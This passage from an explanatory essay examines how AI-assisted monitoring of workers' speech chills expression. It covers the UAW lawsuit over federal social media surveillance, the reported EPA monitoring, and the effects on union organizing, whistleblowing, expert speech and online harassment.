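In United Auto Workers' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the unions distinguish their case from Laird by arguing that the army's surveillance didn't single out particular views and that the activists could point only to possible later misuse of the files. In the new case, officials had said which views they were looking for, promised to punish people who expressed them, and revoked visas. The unions also argue that the test is objective, so the court should ask whether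 the government's conduct would deter a person of ordinary firmness. Under that test, the threats matter much more than whether one nervous member stayed silent.

The government replied that the unions hadn't identified a member who faced a sufficiently immediate threat from a particular agency. It said the survey didn't show what each person understood about the monitoring, what they had wanted to say, or whether they would soon apply for a visa. These are fair criticisms of the survey as proof, but at this stage a judge normally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to an injury.

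In May, the unions told the judge that a new Supreme Court decision supported their standing (Smith, 2026, *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit*). On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the unions could sue both for their members and for the harm to themselves as organizations. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, calls this the first major ruling in their favor.

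The judge hasn't decided whether the monitoring works as the unions describe or whether it is unconstitutional. He ordered the government to answer the complaint by October 16 and called both sides to a conference on October 21. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* listed no further ruling as of November 14. The next stages should let the government question the unions about their survey and let the unions ask how the AI tools work.

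The ruling may help government workers who want to challenge monitoring before anyone is fired. It does little for Denise, who is applying to a private bank. Even if a state law protected her speech, a federal court would require a more concrete injury than her decision not to post a joke.

### Reports of AI monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency

In April 2025, Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's government efficiency team was introducing AI to monitor staff. The software would reportedly look for language hostile to President Trump or Musk, including in the workplace chat and meeting program Microsoft Teams. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, one of whom recalled a manager warning, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

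The EPA answered that it was considering AI to make its work more efficient but wasn't using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. This didn't settle whether the agency was monitoring messages, since it could do so without using the results to decide who keeps a job. No later inquiry seems to have published findings that confirm or rule out the monitoring.

The report concerned messages on work systems, which employers generally have much more freedom to read than posts on personal accounts. It is weak evidence about the screening of off-duty speech, but it shows how little monitoring may be needed to make people careful. A manager who passes on such a warning can silence a team even if nobody installs the software. Staff can't easily test the rumor, because they would have to write something hostile and see what happens.

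### Organizing

Unions depend on people being willing to appear in public, so a worker who avoids being seen at a rally weakens the union even if they still support it. Twelve CWA respondents said they had changed or reduced their union activity because of the monitoring. In the AFT, 82 said they had changed their activity, and dozens of AFT and UAW members reported doing less. Some avoided rallies or covered their faces at them, some kept their names off meeting minutes and union web pages, and one UAW member gave up a leadership role. The UAW reports that some supporters didn't vote in a union election because they feared surveillance.

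Other members, especially citizens, became more active in response. The unions published no totals showing whether the gains outweighed the losses. The people who withdrew were more often noncitizens, so even if the gains were larger, a union that hears less from noncitizens may represent them less well.

Companies have also watched workers organize online. In 2020 the news site Vice reported that Amazon staff were monitoring dozens of private Facebook groups run by its delivery drivers and tracking topics including planned strikes and protests. Amazon said the practice didn't meet its standards and that it had stopped. Nobody seems to have measured whether the drivers posted less afterward or moved to groups Amazon hadn't found.

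### Whistleblowing and public expertise

Monitoring makes it easier to find out who reported wrongdoing, and workers who are identified often face retaliation. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or been threatened with them. Language models that can link an anonymous account to a named person increase that risk for anyone who posts about an employer under a pseudonym.

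In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, installed software on the work computers of scientists who had complained to Congress that the agency was approving unsafe devices. The software took pictures of their screens and captured private emails to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. The agency said it was investigating leaks of confidential information. In 2012 the federal office that protects whistleblowers warned agencies that targeting such communications could be illegal.

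Most whistleblowers first raise a problem inside their organization, and screening public posts wouldn't necessarily discourage them from doing so. Screening may matter more when internal complaints fail. No study seems to have measured whether employers that screen posts receive fewer internal or external reports of wrongdoing.

Protest letters by federal employees in 2025 give a rough idea of how many people will criticize an employer under their own names. In June, 92 employees of the National Institutes of Health signed one openly, and about 250 more supported it anonymously. At the EPA, more than 170 signed a similar letter by name and about 100 anonymously. The EPA put about 140 of the signers on leave and later fired several. In August, about 35 employees of the federal disaster agency signed their own letter by name and 141 signed anonymously.

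About 27%, 63% and 20% of signers therefore gave their names. The drop after the EPA's punishments looks like a chilling effect, but the share was nearly as low for the first letter, before the EPA had punished anyone. The agencies also have different staffs, and the letters can't show how many people wanted to sign but didn't dare, even anonymously.

When experts hold back, the public may lose knowledge that few others have. In November 2023, the Middle East Scholar Barometer surveyed 936 scholars. Of those in the United States, 82% said they censored themselves when speaking professionally about Israel and the Palestinians, including 98% of assistant professors, who usually don't have permanent jobs yet. The difference suggests job security matters, although younger scholars may also hold different views. The survey covered all professional speech during a period of unusual pressure, soon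 after the Hamas attack and the start of the war in Gaza, so it doesn't measure the effect of screening posts.

Some noncitizens have also withdrawn from teaching and public argument. The CWA member with the Instagram account dropped Palestine from a course because recordings of the lectures might appear online. Researchers who study online platforms have faced a separate threat from a State Department policy. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the policy because it had probably targeted people unlawfully for their views and their work on content moderation. The unions cited that ruling in their own case.

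### Less harassment as a possible gain

Some of the silence that monitoring causes is welcome. If a man stops threatening a colleague because their employer might find the messages, she is safer and may also speak more. In a 2017 Pew survey of 4,248 American adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed online.

Some evidence suggests that disapproval can change how people behave online. In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientist Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke white men who had used a racist slur against other users. The men used the slur less after a rebuke from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers, while rebukes from other accounts had little effect. An employer's rebuke might work better, because an employer has far more power over its staff than a stranger on Twitter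 does. But the men in the experiment were rebuked for something they had just written, whereas a job applicant may never learn which post caused a rejection.

Making people identifiable seems, on its own, to reduce hostile comments less than one might expect. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities, and the regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by only about one percentage point. The country's constitutional court struck the law down in 2012. In Germany, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied more than 500,000 comments on online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. Many of the named commenters probably thought they were defending a good cause and were happy to be seen doing it. Someone who believes an insult is deserved may not expect an employer to object.

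Monitoring can also make conduct worse. In an experiment with 200 American workers, Chase Thiel and colleagues found that those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own behavior. The experiment concerned surveillance of work, and people may feel differently about an employer that reads their public posts.

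No study appears to have compared harassment or threats before and after an employer began screening. Without one, nobody can say whether screening prevents abuse, moves it to private accounts or has no effect. An employer could start by counting complaints about abuse between colleagues in the year before screening begins and the year after. A rise in complaints might not mean more abuse, because staff might report more if they became more confident that someone would act.
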